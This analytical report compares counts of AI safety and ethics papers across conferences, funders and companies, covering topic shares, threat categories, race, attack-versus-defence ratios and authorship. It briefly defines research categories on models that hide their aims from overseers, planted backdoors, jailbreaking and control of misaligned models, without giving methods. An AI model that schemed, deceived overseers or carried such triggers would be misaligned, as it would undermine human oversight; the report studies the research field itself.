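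Interpretability was probably still the largest topic in 2025. The combined group for interpretability and monitoring has 417 papers that year, and at least 399 of them must be about interpretability, because monitoring has only 18 papers in the whole study. Alignment training has only 398 papers over all six years, so it can't have been larger. Red-teaming has 422, so it could have led in 2025 only if nearly all of them appeared that year.

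Preprints suggest that the decline may not last. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* gives yearly counts of arXiv papers that match terms such as "mechanistic interpretability" and "sparse autoencoders" (a tool for finding meaningful patterns inside a model). It also gives a count of safety papers in general, from a separate search:

| Year | Interpretability papers | Safety papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
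| 2021 | 69 | 351 | 20% |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 | 19% |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 | 14% |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | 12% |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | 17% |

Some of the interpretability papers may be missing from the safety search, so the ratio is not a true share. Still, the interpretability count grew more slowly than the safety count until 2024 and faster in 2025. Authors often post a preprint months before the conference, so some of the 2025 increase would appear in the 2026 proceedings.

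### Which topic led before 2023?

In the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva and Oduro's data, interpretability was already far ahead in 2020.

This disagreement arose either because the tracker counted attack papers that Silva and Oduro left out of safety, or because they counted interpretability papers that the tracker did not, or both. It cannot come from the boundary between red-teaming and adversarial robustness, because Silva and Oduro have only six papers for 2020 on attacks, alignment training, safeguards and evaluations combined.

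Silva and Oduro probably left out attack papers because of their classification rules. They class attacks on narrow vision models as reliability rather than safety, and conferences published few papers on language models in 2020, so most attack research could not count as safety. They don't restrict interpretability research by type of model, so work on almost any kind of network could count.

Some of the rise from 18% to 60% would therefore have occurred even if interest in attacks had stayed the same, as researchers turned to attacking chatbots.

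A small change in the rule could have a large effect on the 2020 figures. If about 24 more attack papers had counted as safety that year, interpretability's share would have been no higher than in 2025. That is a small number compared with the 168 security and safety papers that Stanford HAI's keyword search found at six conferences in 2020. But a broader rule would also add attack papers in 2025 and lower interpretability's share that year. Without yearly counts of papers on vision-model attacks, we can't tell whether interpretability's share would still show a decline.

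Older research also casts doubt on the 56%. Toner and Acharya examined clusters that include attacks on image classifiers, and interpretability made up about a third of the relevant papers. That is close to Silva and Oduro's figure for 2025. The match may be a coincidence because the corpora are so different, but it suggests that interpretability may never have been half the field if the field is defined more broadly.

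The rule that excludes papers mentioning safety only in passing may have skewed the 2020 mix further. Judging by the gap that Silva and Oduro report between their two passes, roughly 140 papers from 2020 were safety candidates, and only about a quarter of them remained after the second pass. In 2025, more than three quarters did. If attack papers in 2020 were especially likely to mention safety only in passing, the second pass would have removed a disproportionate number of them.

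The language-processing conferences may also explain some of the disagreement, if researchers publishing there were already studying the inner workings of language models in 2020. The tracker's early ranking is based on only 105 safety papers over three years, spread across as many as 17 topics, so a few papers could decide which topic comes first. The safest reading is that interpretability leads both counts from 2023, and that the order before then depends on whether attacks on image classifiers count as safety.

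### Agent foundations and ethics

Agent foundations is mathematical theory about how idealised agents would reason and act. Its share of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, and they write that it almost disappeared. But the number of agent foundations papers at these conferences hardly changed, with six in 2020, an average of about six a year from 2021 to 2024, and eight in 2025. The share fell because the number of papers on other safety topics grew.

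Work on foundations may have declined, but conference counts would barely reflect this because most of that work appeared on the Alignment Forum. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, abstract theory stopped convincing donors as researchers began working with real language models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the topic began, moved from technical research to communications and policy in 2024.

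Ethics research was much more stable than safety research. It stayed between about 5% and 7% of accepted papers from 2020 to 2025, and its mix of topics changed little, with fairness near 40% of ethics papers and privacy near 22%. But the mix varies by conference. Almost half the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML are about privacy, while those at FAccT and AIES are spread across governance, participation and accountability.

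Ethics researchers did study language models, even though the topic shares stayed stable. Silva and Oduro's approximate count of papers about race that study language models or other generative models rose from one in 2020 to 37 in 2025, roughly half of that year's papers focused on race. This change doesn't appear in the topic shares because the ethics categories mostly name a harm or a value, so a paper on unfair credit scoring and one on an unfair chatbot both count as fairness.

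Most of the safety categories name a technique, so they are more sensitive than the ethics categories to changes in the systems people study. The contrast between a changing safety field and a stable ethics field therefore comes partly from how Silva and Oduro defined their categories. Chalkidis and Søgaard, who sort by area of harm, also found a stable order, with false information and discrimination remaining the two largest areas from 2022 to 2025.

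### Did chat models cause the change?

Silva and Oduro link the growth of red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards to the deployment of chat models. One way to test this is to compare the growth of safety research with the growth of language-model research in general.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted key phrases from 80,814 papers accepted between 2017 and 2025 by ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, ACL and the computer-vision conference CVPR. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a key phrase containing "language model". The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. These papers' share of the total rose from under 4% in 2022 to 19% in 2025. Chalkidis and Søgaard's broader search for generative AI found a rise from 15% to 50% over the same three years.

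Safety research and language-model research both grew rapidly in 2023 and 2024, which is consistent with new models giving safety researchers more to study. But language-model papers grew about fourfold between 2023 and 2025, while safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count grew eightfold. If safety papers had grown only as fast as language-model papers, there would have been about 630 in 2025 instead of 1,282. The supply of new models could therefore explain about half of that year's total, and the rest came from safety research growing faster than language-model research.

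The differences between topics are also consistent with chat models driving the growth, because the topics that need a chat model grew most. Those topics (attacks, alignment training, safeguards and evaluations) went from six papers in 2020 to about 770 in 2025. Interpretability, which can use almost any neural network, went from 19 to 417. Agent foundations, which needs no model, went from six to eight.

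However, this pattern is partly a result of the definition, because Silva and Oduro's safety class covers research on "highly capable systems", and few such systems existed in 2020.

Sudden growth is also common in AI research. Khanbayov and Kurban describe topics that stay marginal for years and then surge across several conferences within one to three years. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images and other data, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025, while reinforcement learning grew smoothly. Safety research grew more like diffusion research, so the abruptness alone does not need a special explanation, such as a sudden change in researchers' values.

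Khanbayov and Kurban also tried to predict which topics will surge in 2026–2028. Their list includes AI agents, reasoning models and models that handle images as well as text. If safety researchers keep following the systems that everyone else studies, their topics may move in the same direction. The predictions are uncertain, because only 27% of the topics that the method flagged in a test on past data went on to surge, compared with 13.5% of all topics.

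### Did new funding cause it?

Grants could have changed the mix by leading researchers to publish more on the topics donors funded. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists 79 grants totaling about $764 million, most of them assigned to a topic, which allows a rough test.

The topics with the most papers received little of this money. Interpretability, the largest topic in both conference counts, received about $1 million in grants. Red-teaming and reward modelling (the part of alignment training that learns what people prefer) received none. Agent foundations, scalable oversight and governance received more money than would be expected from their arXiv output.

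The list has no grants for evaluations before 2024 and about $97 million from 2024 onward, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. Papers for the 2024 conferences were mostly finished by the time these grants were made.

Overall funding does not closely match the number of papers either. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety peaked at about $82 million in 2021. By 2024 it had fallen to about $28 million, or about $50 million by the organisation's own estimate, even as the number of safety papers multiplied. Large government programmes began to arrive in 2023, which left little time to fund work presented in 2024.

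The test has serious gaps, though. It leaves out what AI companies spend on their own research, which may matter most for interpretability. It also counts $326 million as field-building, a category that covers fellowships and general programmes. A fellow funded by such a grant in 2021 may have published an interpretability paper in 2024, but the list would not link the two. The arXiv counts are also approximate. The author calls them a proxy and treats all causal explanations as open to dispute.

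The evidence counts against the idea that donors chose the topics that grew, but earlier funding may still have paid to train many of the people who later worked on those topics.

### How much is older work under a new name?

Some of the apparent growth may come from relabelling. Researchers might now describe an adversarial example as a jailbreak, or a filter for abusive comments as a safeguard.

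If relabelling explained the whole increase in safety's share, narrow counts would rise while broad counts, which already included the older work, stayed flat. The evidence partly matches this. Between 2022 and 2025, safety's share rose by about five percentage points in the tracker and about three in Chalkidis and Søgaard's broad keyword count, but hardly changed in Stanford HAI's count of security and safety papers. The share in Stanford HAI's count may be flat only because the keyword list misses newer work.

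Silva and Oduro's totals show that relabelled attack research can explain only part of the growth in safety's share of accepted papers. They count 549 papers on red-teaming and adversarial robustness over the six years. Even if all 549 appeared in 2025 and were relabelled older work, there would still be 733 other safety papers that year, or 3.6% of accepted papers. Safety papers of every kind made up only 0.5% in 2020, so safety's share would have grown at least sevenfold without them.

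Relabelling could affect other topics too. Some work now published as interpretability might once have been presented as explaining a narrow model's output, which Silva and Oduro class as reliability. If many papers moved from reliability to safety, the reliability class should have shrunk as safety grew. They say they will release the labels for both classes, so readers should be able to check.

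Work can also lose the safety label, as much RLHF research did once the method became standard practice. Silva and Oduro found just 398 papers on alignment training in six years, far fewer than the RLHF papers that appeared on arXiv in 2025 alone. This is partly because arXiv is much larger than the ten conferences they covered, but a classifier that sorts papers by main purpose would also put much RLHF research in general machine learning, even though safety researchers helped develop the method.

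An old method with a new label may address a different harm. Tricking an image classifier into misreading a road sign could cause a crash, while tricking a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon could help someone attack many people. A researcher who moves from the first problem to the second may use similar mathematics, but the new paper still adds to what is known about misuse of language models, even though it doesn't show that another person has joined the field. Tracing authors would separate growth in research on a topic from growth in the number of researchers, for example by checking how many people who wrote red-teaming papers in 2025 had published on adversarial examples before 2022.

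## Which threats do the papers address?

The existing counts don't show which threats most AI safety papers address, because they classify papers by topic and each of the largest topics is relevant to several threats. The categories tied to a single catastrophic threat account for 1.3% of safety papers in Silva and Oduro's ten-venue study and 4.3% in the conference tracker.

A direct count would record each paper's threat model. Silva and Oduro have part of this information, because they used a language model to describe the harm in each abstract in up to ten words. Once they release the coded papers, anyone could sort those descriptions by threat. Until then, readers have to infer threats from topics.

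### From topics to threats

Besides misuse and misalignment, a mapping needs a category for societal harm, such as discrimination or dependence on chatbots, and one for accidents. In an accident, a system fails at its task without being attacked or having a misaligned aim. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a chapter of a planned textbook on AI safety, instead treats accidents as a factor that makes misuse and misalignment more likely and more severe. But much older robustness research is about accidents, so a count of papers needs a separate category for them.

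The table places each topic under the threat it mainly serves, or in the last row if no single threat dominates.

| Main threat | Topics | Ten-venue study | Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Scalable oversight, agent foundations, scheming and deception, control, model organisms | 169 (8%) | 239 (10%) |
| Misuse | Safeguards, biorisk | 125 (6%) | 202 (9%) |
| Accident | None | 0 | 0 |
| Societal harm | None | 0 | 0 |
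| More than one | Interpretability, red-teaming, alignment training, adversarial robustness, evaluations, auditing, monitoring, multi-agent safety, governance, forecasting | 1,887 (86%) | 1,885 (81%) |

"Model organisms" are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the result. The table leaves out three papers on AI welfare, which concern harm to AI systems.

These assignments are judgement calls. For example, safeguards also block slurs, and moving them to the last row would raise that row's share to 92% in the ten-venue study and 90% in the tracker. But under any reasonable assignment, most papers fall in the last row.

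The rows for accidents and societal harm are empty because both counts put most papers on those threats in their reliability and ethics classes.

A broader scheme shows what is missing. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh labelled papers with specific risks, which is the closest anyone has come to a count by threat:

| Risk | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| Noisy data, poor performance and brittle models (six labels) | 339 |
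| Deployment in the physical world | 154 |
| Unintended misalignment from fine-tuning | 78 |
| Cyberattacks | 40 |
| Backdoors | 22 |
| Design of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | 21 |
| Political destabilisation and AI-assisted coups | 20 |
| Removal of safety training from open-weight models | 14 |
| Collusion between AI agents | 6 |

The first two rows mostly describe accidents. They outnumber weapons, cyberattacks and coups combined by about six to one.

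Even these labels don't correspond neatly to threats. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that somebody plants in a model on purpose, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list backdoors under "lack of monitoring", the same heading as AI welfare. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which uses a language model to sort papers into eight clusters, has a similar problem. A paper on phishing could fit either its description of ransomware, phishing and misinformation spread for profit, or its description of malicious use in general, which also covers attacks on AI systems and violations of privacy.

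### The three largest topics

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers in the ten-venue study, and all three are hard to match to a particular threat. For example, interpretability tools can help researchers look for deception, dangerous knowledge or racial bias.

In red-teaming, the threat depends on what the attacker asks for. The same method of getting past a model's restrictions might produce help with a weapon, abuse aimed at an ethnic group, or a lie to the model's own developers. An abstract may report only how often the method worked and omit what the attacker asked for.

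Alignment training has the opposite difficulty, because one round can address several threats. Developers may teach a model to refuse to help criminals, which addresses misuse, to avoid insulting people, which addresses societal harm, and to do what its users actually want, which addresses misalignment.

Reading the full papers would help, but some still couldn't be matched to a single threat, because many researchers don't have one in mind. A better count would allow several threats per paper. Silva and Oduro already allow several research methods per paper, so a paper can count both as an attack and as an analysis of a model's internals.

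### Research on single catastrophic threats

Four categories are narrow enough to indicate work on a catastrophic threat:

| Category | What the papers study | Ten-venue study | Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or act autonomously in harmful ways | 11 | 55 |
| Scheming and deception | Whether a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it | 14 | 34 |
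| Control | How to prevent damage even if a model is misaligned | 2 | 9 |
| Biorisk | How AI affects the danger from biological weapons | 1 | 3 |
| Total | | 28 (1.3%) | 101 (4.3%) |

Dangerous-capability evaluations account for 44 of the 73 papers by which the totals differ. The most likely reason is that the tracker lacks Silva and Oduro's categories for evaluations of harm and trustworthiness (91 papers) and auditing (13). The tracker may therefore count a paper that tests a model for several kinds of harm as a dangerous-capability evaluation.

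Adding those two categories would raise the ten-venue total from 28 papers (1.3%) to 132 (6.0%), which is more than the tracker's 4.3%. The 6.0% figure is too high because many of the extra papers have little to do with catastrophe. But the choice of which kinds of evaluation to count still changes the share more than the choice between the ten venues and the tracker does.

The tracker also includes 2026, and most research on these subjects is recent. That probably explains some of the gap but not all of it. To explain all of it, the tracker's share would have had to jump from 1.3% through 2025 to about 8% in 2026.

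Both counts also understate the work on these threats, because they report only each paper's main topic. Silva and Oduro's model could also record a secondary topic, so a red-teaming paper about pathogens may have biorisk as its second label. Counting both labels would be a simple improvement once the data are available. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 21 occurrences of weapon design, which also suggests that labelling by risk identifies more of this work, although they searched a different corpus and included chemical and nuclear weapons.

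Silva and Oduro write that research on catastrophic risk makes up 1.3% of safety output, which surprises them because catastrophe is so central to the public case for AI safety. The figure shows only that few papers have one of these four subjects as their main topic. Adding scalable oversight, agent foundations and model organisms, which mostly address misalignment, raises the share to 8% in the ten-venue study and 13% in the tracker. These higher shares still exclude interpretability research by people worried about catastrophe and hazardous work that researchers withhold.

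Still, both original figures are small. The four categories contain about one in 2,500 papers in the ten-venue study and one in 550 in the tracker. No plausible reclassification of borderline papers would make control or biorisk a common subject at these conferences.

This counts against another part of Silva and Oduro's argument, that AI companies' safety policies, which focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, shape which evaluations people build and which research gets published. If that influence were strong, we would expect more papers directly on those threats. The influence may be stronger in topics such as red-teaming, but the counts can't measure it there.

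### Harm to people in abstracts

Silva and Oduro also checked whether each abstract mentions harm to people or social groups, even in a single sentence. They found such a mention in 246 of 2,182 safety abstracts (11%) and 3,286 of 4,226 ethics abstracts (78%). The safety share barely changed as the field grew, from 10.6% in 2020–2022 to 11.3% in 2023–2025, although only 17 abstracts from the earlier period mention such harm.

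Part of this contrast comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro define ethics research as work on the harms AI systems cause to people and groups, so one would expect most ethics abstracts to mention such harms. They told the model not to count an abstract in either class as mentioning harm to people if it mentions only "harmful content" or catastrophic risk. A safety abstract that warns of human extinction and names no other harm is therefore not counted, and the 11% is closer to the share of safety abstracts that name a specific harm short of catastrophe.

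The share varies widely by topic:

| Topic | Abstracts that mention harm to people |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 2% |
| Scalable oversight | 5% |
| Adversarial robustness | 7% |
| Safeguards | 8% |
| Alignment training | 17% |
| Red-teaming | 22% |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | 26% |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | 46% |

The figure for safeguards is surprisingly low, given that they are usually meant to protect someone. Authors often describe what a safeguard blocks as "harmful content", which doesn't count as naming a threat.

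Interpretability lowers the average because it is the largest topic and its papers mention people least. Without it, the share would be about 16%. This is still far below the ethics figure, so the mix of topics explains only a little of the difference.

A separate label records the words each abstract uses to describe harm. Of the safety abstracts, 37% describe no harm, and at least half describe a harm without mentioning the people affected. The latter group typically uses words about the model's behaviour, such as "attacks", "outputs" and "jailbreak".

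Silva and Oduro take this as evidence that safety research defines harm in terms of the model. That describes the abstracts fairly, but it is weaker evidence of why people do the research. A researcher presenting a new tool for reading a model's internal states has little reason to say in the abstract who might get hurt.

The label seems reasonably sound. When the study's model and the second model disagreed about it, the author who reviewed the disputes agreed with the study's model in 25 of 32 cases.

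### Race in safety research

Only eight of the 2,182 safety abstracts mention race, and six of those mention it just as an attribute in a dataset. No abstract names Black or African-diaspora communities. The category for harm and trustworthiness evaluations explicitly includes biased outputs, but none of its 91 papers treats race as a substantial subject.

Across both classes, Silva and Oduro found 254 papers that focus on race. Only three describe the racial harm in safety terms. The three ethics conferences published 139 of the 254 (55%), though they supplied 2.5% of the corpus. The four machine-learning conferences published 30.

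Silva and Oduro interpret these results using the work of Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats the white bourgeois man as if he stood for all humanity. They argue that AI safety does the same by counting a harm as a catastrophe if it would reach him, while counting severe harm to Black people as bias.

In several papers, researchers found that filters for toxic language, hate-speech classifiers or alignment training harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers presented these results as ethics research, even though the tools were supposed to make systems safer.

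Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definition sends most work on social bias to ethics, so they rest their argument on the three measures that don't use the class labels. These measures are not equally independent of the definition:

- **Mentions of race in safety papers** still depend on it. The rule moves most papers on racial bias out of the safety class before anyone checks how often safety papers mention race.
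- **Vocabulary** avoids that problem, but "bias" and "fairness" are the usual words for racial harm, and they are also typical ethics vocabulary. It would be surprising if many abstracts described racial harm in other terms.
- **Where the papers appear** is the strongest measure, because a conference's programme doesn't depend on how anyone later classifies its papers.

The evidence on venues supports the claim that research on racial harm stayed mostly outside machine-learning conferences while safety research grew there. It doesn't show that safety research displaced research on racial harm. Race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, and their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.24% to 0.34%.

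### Papers by area of harm

Chalkidis and Søgaard counted papers by area of harm. The two largest areas were discrimination and "information hazards", their term for false or misleading information. Malicious use came third and harmful content, such as violent or sexual material, came fourth, both with far fewer papers.

Harm to users' thinking and mental health was the threat with the fewest papers, 10 of about 18,000 in 2025. Chalkidis and Søgaard found no papers on deskilling (the loss of skills through reliance on AI) and only two on addiction. One is about suggesting breaks to users of online platforms, and the other calls for regulation of highly personalised generative AI.

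They also searched the documents that seven leading AI developers published about their models, and checked these matches by hand. The pattern was similar. The developers discussed discrimination from the start and gave more attention to cyberattacks and weapons in the last two years of the period, but said little about deskilling or addiction.

Sorting papers by harm doesn't fully identify the threat either. The largest area, "information hazards", combines at least two threats: accidents, such as a chatbot getting a fact wrong, and misuse, such as a person spreading disinformation. The published totals don't separate them.

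The figure of 10 papers also depends on the search terms. The published list of terms for this area includes "cognitive" and "psychological", which almost certainly appear in more than ten of 18,000 abstracts, so Chalkidis and Søgaard must have narrowed the search considerably. The list doesn't include "sycophancy", a model's tendency to agree too readily with its user, which *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* groups with addictiveness.

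Research on these harms also appears outside technical AI conferences. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite a study of deskilling among doctors from a medical journal and a survey on critical thinking from a human–computer interaction conference. Their count is good evidence that technical AI conferences rarely cover these harms, but not that few researchers study them.

They suggest five reasons for the pattern:

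1. Companies have to comply with laws on matters such as discrimination.
2. Companies also want products that customers trust and feel comfortable using.
3. Some harms are easier to identify in a piece of text or an image.
4. Researchers prefer problems on which they can expect quick progress.
5. Academics follow the industry's agenda because companies have most of the money, computing power and talent.

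These are conjectures. Chalkidis and Søgaard say that the list relies heavily on their own perception and that future work should test it.

Their results fit some of the reasons better than others. They describe harmful content as easy to identify and false information as harder, yet false information is one of the two largest areas and harmful content is one of the smaller ones, so ease of identification can't be the main factor. Commercial interest fits better, since a chatbot that makes things up is a worse product, but that doesn't show it caused the pattern.

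### Attacks and defences

Counts of AI security research often separate papers on attacking AI systems from papers on defending them. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) classified the papers cited in 16 systematisation papers, reviews that organise what is known about a subject. After removing duplicates, Zhang found 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In another set of surveys, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1.

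The higher figure exaggerates the imbalance, because an average of ratios gives a small, lopsided survey as much weight as a large, balanced one. The figure also leaves out a survey on machine unlearning that cites 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers. Pooling the papers from the 16 surveys with figures for both gives 641 attack papers and 442 defence papers, a ratio of 1.45 to 1.

Even the 1.24 ratio depends on which reviews Zhang included. One review of a particular class of attacks cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers, while a review of defences with mathematical guarantees cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Leaving out the first could bring the ratio close to one, and leaving out the second would raise it substantially. Most of the 16 reviews cite more attack papers than defence papers, so there is probably some imbalance, but its size is uncertain.

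The ratio of attack to defence papers also varies by venue. Among the cited papers, security venues published 2.1 attack papers for every defence paper, and AI venues published 1.12. The AI venues differed widely. Defence papers slightly outnumbered attack papers at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and AAAI, but attack papers were far more common at computer-vision conferences.

Zhang attributes the imbalance partly to different standards of proof. An attack has to work only once, whereas people expect a defence to hold against many attackers without making the system less useful. Companies may also keep their defences private while outsiders publish attacks. One objection is that a young field should study attacks first, because nobody can defend against threats they don't understand. Zhang finds this less convincing for subjects that researchers have studied for years.

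All these figures cover only the papers that reviewers chose to cite. They also provide little information about threats, because an attack paper shows that someone could make a system fail but often doesn't specify who would want to or what harm would follow.

### Research and recorded incidents

Another way to judge the mix of threats is to compare it with harm that has already happened. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study of how AI companies handle reports of security flaws, compared papers from four computer-security conferences with about 320 incidents up to December 2024 that involved companies in its sample.

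The papers focused on different problems from the incidents. Of the incidents, 26% involved discrimination or toxic content, 25% involved failures or limitations of AI systems, and 15% involved misinformation. More than half the papers were about technical weaknesses in models, such as vulnerability to manipulated inputs, corrupted training data and copying without permission. Piao and colleagues warn that this comparison is less precise than the rest of their study.

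Part of the mismatch comes from looking only at security conferences. False information and discrimination are the two largest areas in Chalkidis and Søgaard's count of machine-learning and language-processing papers, and both are common among the incidents. Researchers study many of the reported harms but tend to publish that work at other conferences.

Incident counts have their own biases. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, which accepts alleged harms and near misses as well as confirmed harm. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), its submissions are mostly news articles, and AI-related harm is underreported in general. Journalists are more likely to cover a chatbot that insults a customer than someone copying a company's model, which may go unnoticed.

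Past incidents are also a poor guide to how much research a possible catastrophe deserves, since that research is meant to prevent even one. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor separately records hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Comparing papers with those records would be fairer to research on harms that haven't occurred yet.

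## Who writes the papers, and what work goes uncounted?

Most safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS have no visible link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. The conference tracker's developers searched the text of about 2,300 safety papers for such links, and about 600 papers (26%) had one.

They took a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders and searched for those names in each paper's acknowledgements and opening matter, where authors give their affiliations. A language model then checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention.

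In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link, but nine papers are too few to make a useful baseline. The totals imply that about a third of the papers from 2020 to 2025 had a link. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%, roughly half the 2020 to 2025 share.

Papers with a link to a safety organisation rose from 5 in 2019 to 150 in 2026, while papers without one rose from 4 to 804. The developers conclude that most of the field's growth comes from outside researchers. They suggest that people who want to help the field should now try to improve the quality and relevance of this research, not just increase the number of papers.

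All the counts of linked papers are minimums. The search covered only listed organisations, first-page affiliations and the first part of the acknowledgements, and the developers estimate it missed about 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 share by only one or two percentage points. An outdated list of organisations would matter more, because papers from newly founded ones would count as outside work and exaggerate the fall. A paper without a link may also come from someone who has worked on misalignment for years at an unlisted university.

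### Who gets credit for a paper?

The tracker's developers also picked a lead organisation for each linked paper. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, led 48 papers. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, led 46, and Google DeepMind led 42. Google DeepMind had at least one affiliated author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

The two rankings differ because company researchers often mentor or co-author work that someone else leads. A university paper with a single DeepMind author counts toward the 107 but not the 42.

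The rules for choosing a lead also favour fellowships. A company counts as the lead only if its own authors led the paper, but a fellowship can count as the lead even if it appears only in the acknowledgements. Mila's count is also inflated, because the classifier sometimes credited it with papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored. Six papers separate the top three, so their order means little.

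Even by the more generous method, the three companies appear on at most 232 papers, about 10% of the total. The true figure is probably lower because some papers have authors from more than one of the companies, though this doesn't account for missed affiliations.

A third method divides credit for each paper among its authors' organisations. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Ilan Strauss and colleagues gave each organisation a share of a paper equal to its share of the authors, so OpenAI gets half a paper if it employs two of the four authors. This reduced the count of safety papers in their sample from 383 to 255 for companies and from 795 to 438 for universities. Universities had about 2.1 times as many safety papers as companies before the adjustment and 1.7 times as many after it.

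The tracker identifies funders from papers' acknowledgements. Open Philanthropy appears in 120 papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute, two smaller funders. These counts understate donors' role, because a researcher whose salary comes from a nonprofit may not thank the nonprofit's donors.

### What three companies published on safety

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They wanted to help other funders avoid duplicating the companies' work.

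They read through the companies' websites and searched arXiv for papers with certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They kept technical papers relevant to preventing large-scale misuse or accidents and assigned each to one category. The table compares their results with the nearest topics in the tracker.

| Company papers | Number | Share | Nearest topics in the tracker | Share |
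|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Alignment training, scalable oversight | 27% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Interpretability | 28% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Adversarial robustness, red-teaming | 25% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Dangerous-capability evaluations | 2% |
| Other | 11 | 14% | Other | 18% |

The companies put more of their output into training methods and evaluations, and less into attacks. The comparison is rough, because the categories don't match exactly and most of the tracker's papers are more recent. There are also only 80 company papers, so each one accounts for more than a percentage point. Delaney and colleagues corrected their first version after finding that a fault in their code had excluded relevant arXiv papers.

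"Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies" reports one paper on model organisms and none on multi-agent safety or on controlling models that might be misaligned. It also considers whether each kind of research would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. On that basis, it predicts that companies will keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and "safety by design" (building systems that are safe from the start, for instance with mathematical proofs about their behaviour).

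The largest category has the clearest commercial use, because training on human feedback also makes chatbots more helpful. This fits the idea that companies favour research that improves their products, though it doesn't show that this was their motive.

### Do companies neglect deployed systems?

Strauss and colleagues looked at a larger and broader set of papers. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. After a keyword search, a language model identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories:

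- testing and evaluation;
- alignment;
- risks after deployment, including addictive or manipulative products;
- ethics and bias;
- multi-agent and agentic safety;
- interpretability and transparency;
- policy and governance;
- privacy and security.

Companies increasingly concentrated their research on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and gave less attention to bias. Both growing categories mostly concern models before release.

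The study's best-known figure comes from a separate keyword search for eight high-risk areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation, copyright and behavioural effects such as persuasion. After adjusting for authorship, Strauss and colleagues found that 67 company papers (4%) and 217 university papers (6%) matched. They take this as evidence that companies severely neglect the risks of products in use.

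The 4% figure may make the neglect look worse than it is, because it is a share of all the companies' generative-AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. Strauss and colleagues also report the proportion of papers in each area that concern safety, from 18% for finance to 94% for copyright. Applying those proportions gives roughly 115 safety papers from companies and universities together, or about one in six of the safety papers in the adjusted sample.

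The keywords listed for medicine are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search could miss an abstract that mentions only patients. It could also match a paper that tests a model on invented hospital records, which gives little evidence of how the model performs in a real hospital.

The comparison between companies and universities is more convincing because the same search covered both. Universities published 2.3 times as many generative-AI papers as the companies, but about six times as many on medicine and more than six times as many on misinformation. The numbers were almost equal (28 and 24) for accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors, so the companies did study at least one problem that directly affects their customers.

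Safety made up about 16% of the companies' generative-AI papers and 12% of the universities'. Companies may publish safety work more readily than work that would help a competitor, so the difference doesn't show that they devote more of their research to safety. If a company completed 100 projects, 10 of them on safety, and published eight of the safety projects and 36 of the other 90, safety would make up 18% of its publications but only 10% of its research.

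### Counting blog posts

Companies publish much of their research as grey literature, meaning outside journals and conference proceedings. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, from January 2026, tries to measure this research using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's online index, which starts in 2023.

The author used a language model to estimate, from each item's title, the probability that it was about safety, capabilities or something else. An item counted as safety if its safety probability rounded to one. The author then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. The author concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly reflects what it published around 2023.

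Anthropic may not have reduced its safety research. As the author points out, the staff who build products such as Claude Code may have started to publish more, which would lower safety's share of the posts even if the number of safety posts stayed the same.

Comparisons between the companies are even weaker. One post may describe a year of experiments and another a minor update, and OpenAI seems to have a higher bar for posting than Anthropic. DeepMind's list consists of papers, which makes it a better guide to how researchers spend their time. The author thinks the biggest flaw in the analysis is that it counts all these items equally.

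OpenAI's 59 posts from 2016 to 2025 average about six a year, so reclassifying one post in a typical year would change that year's share by about 17 percentage points. A title also gives the model much less information than an abstract, which the conference counts used.

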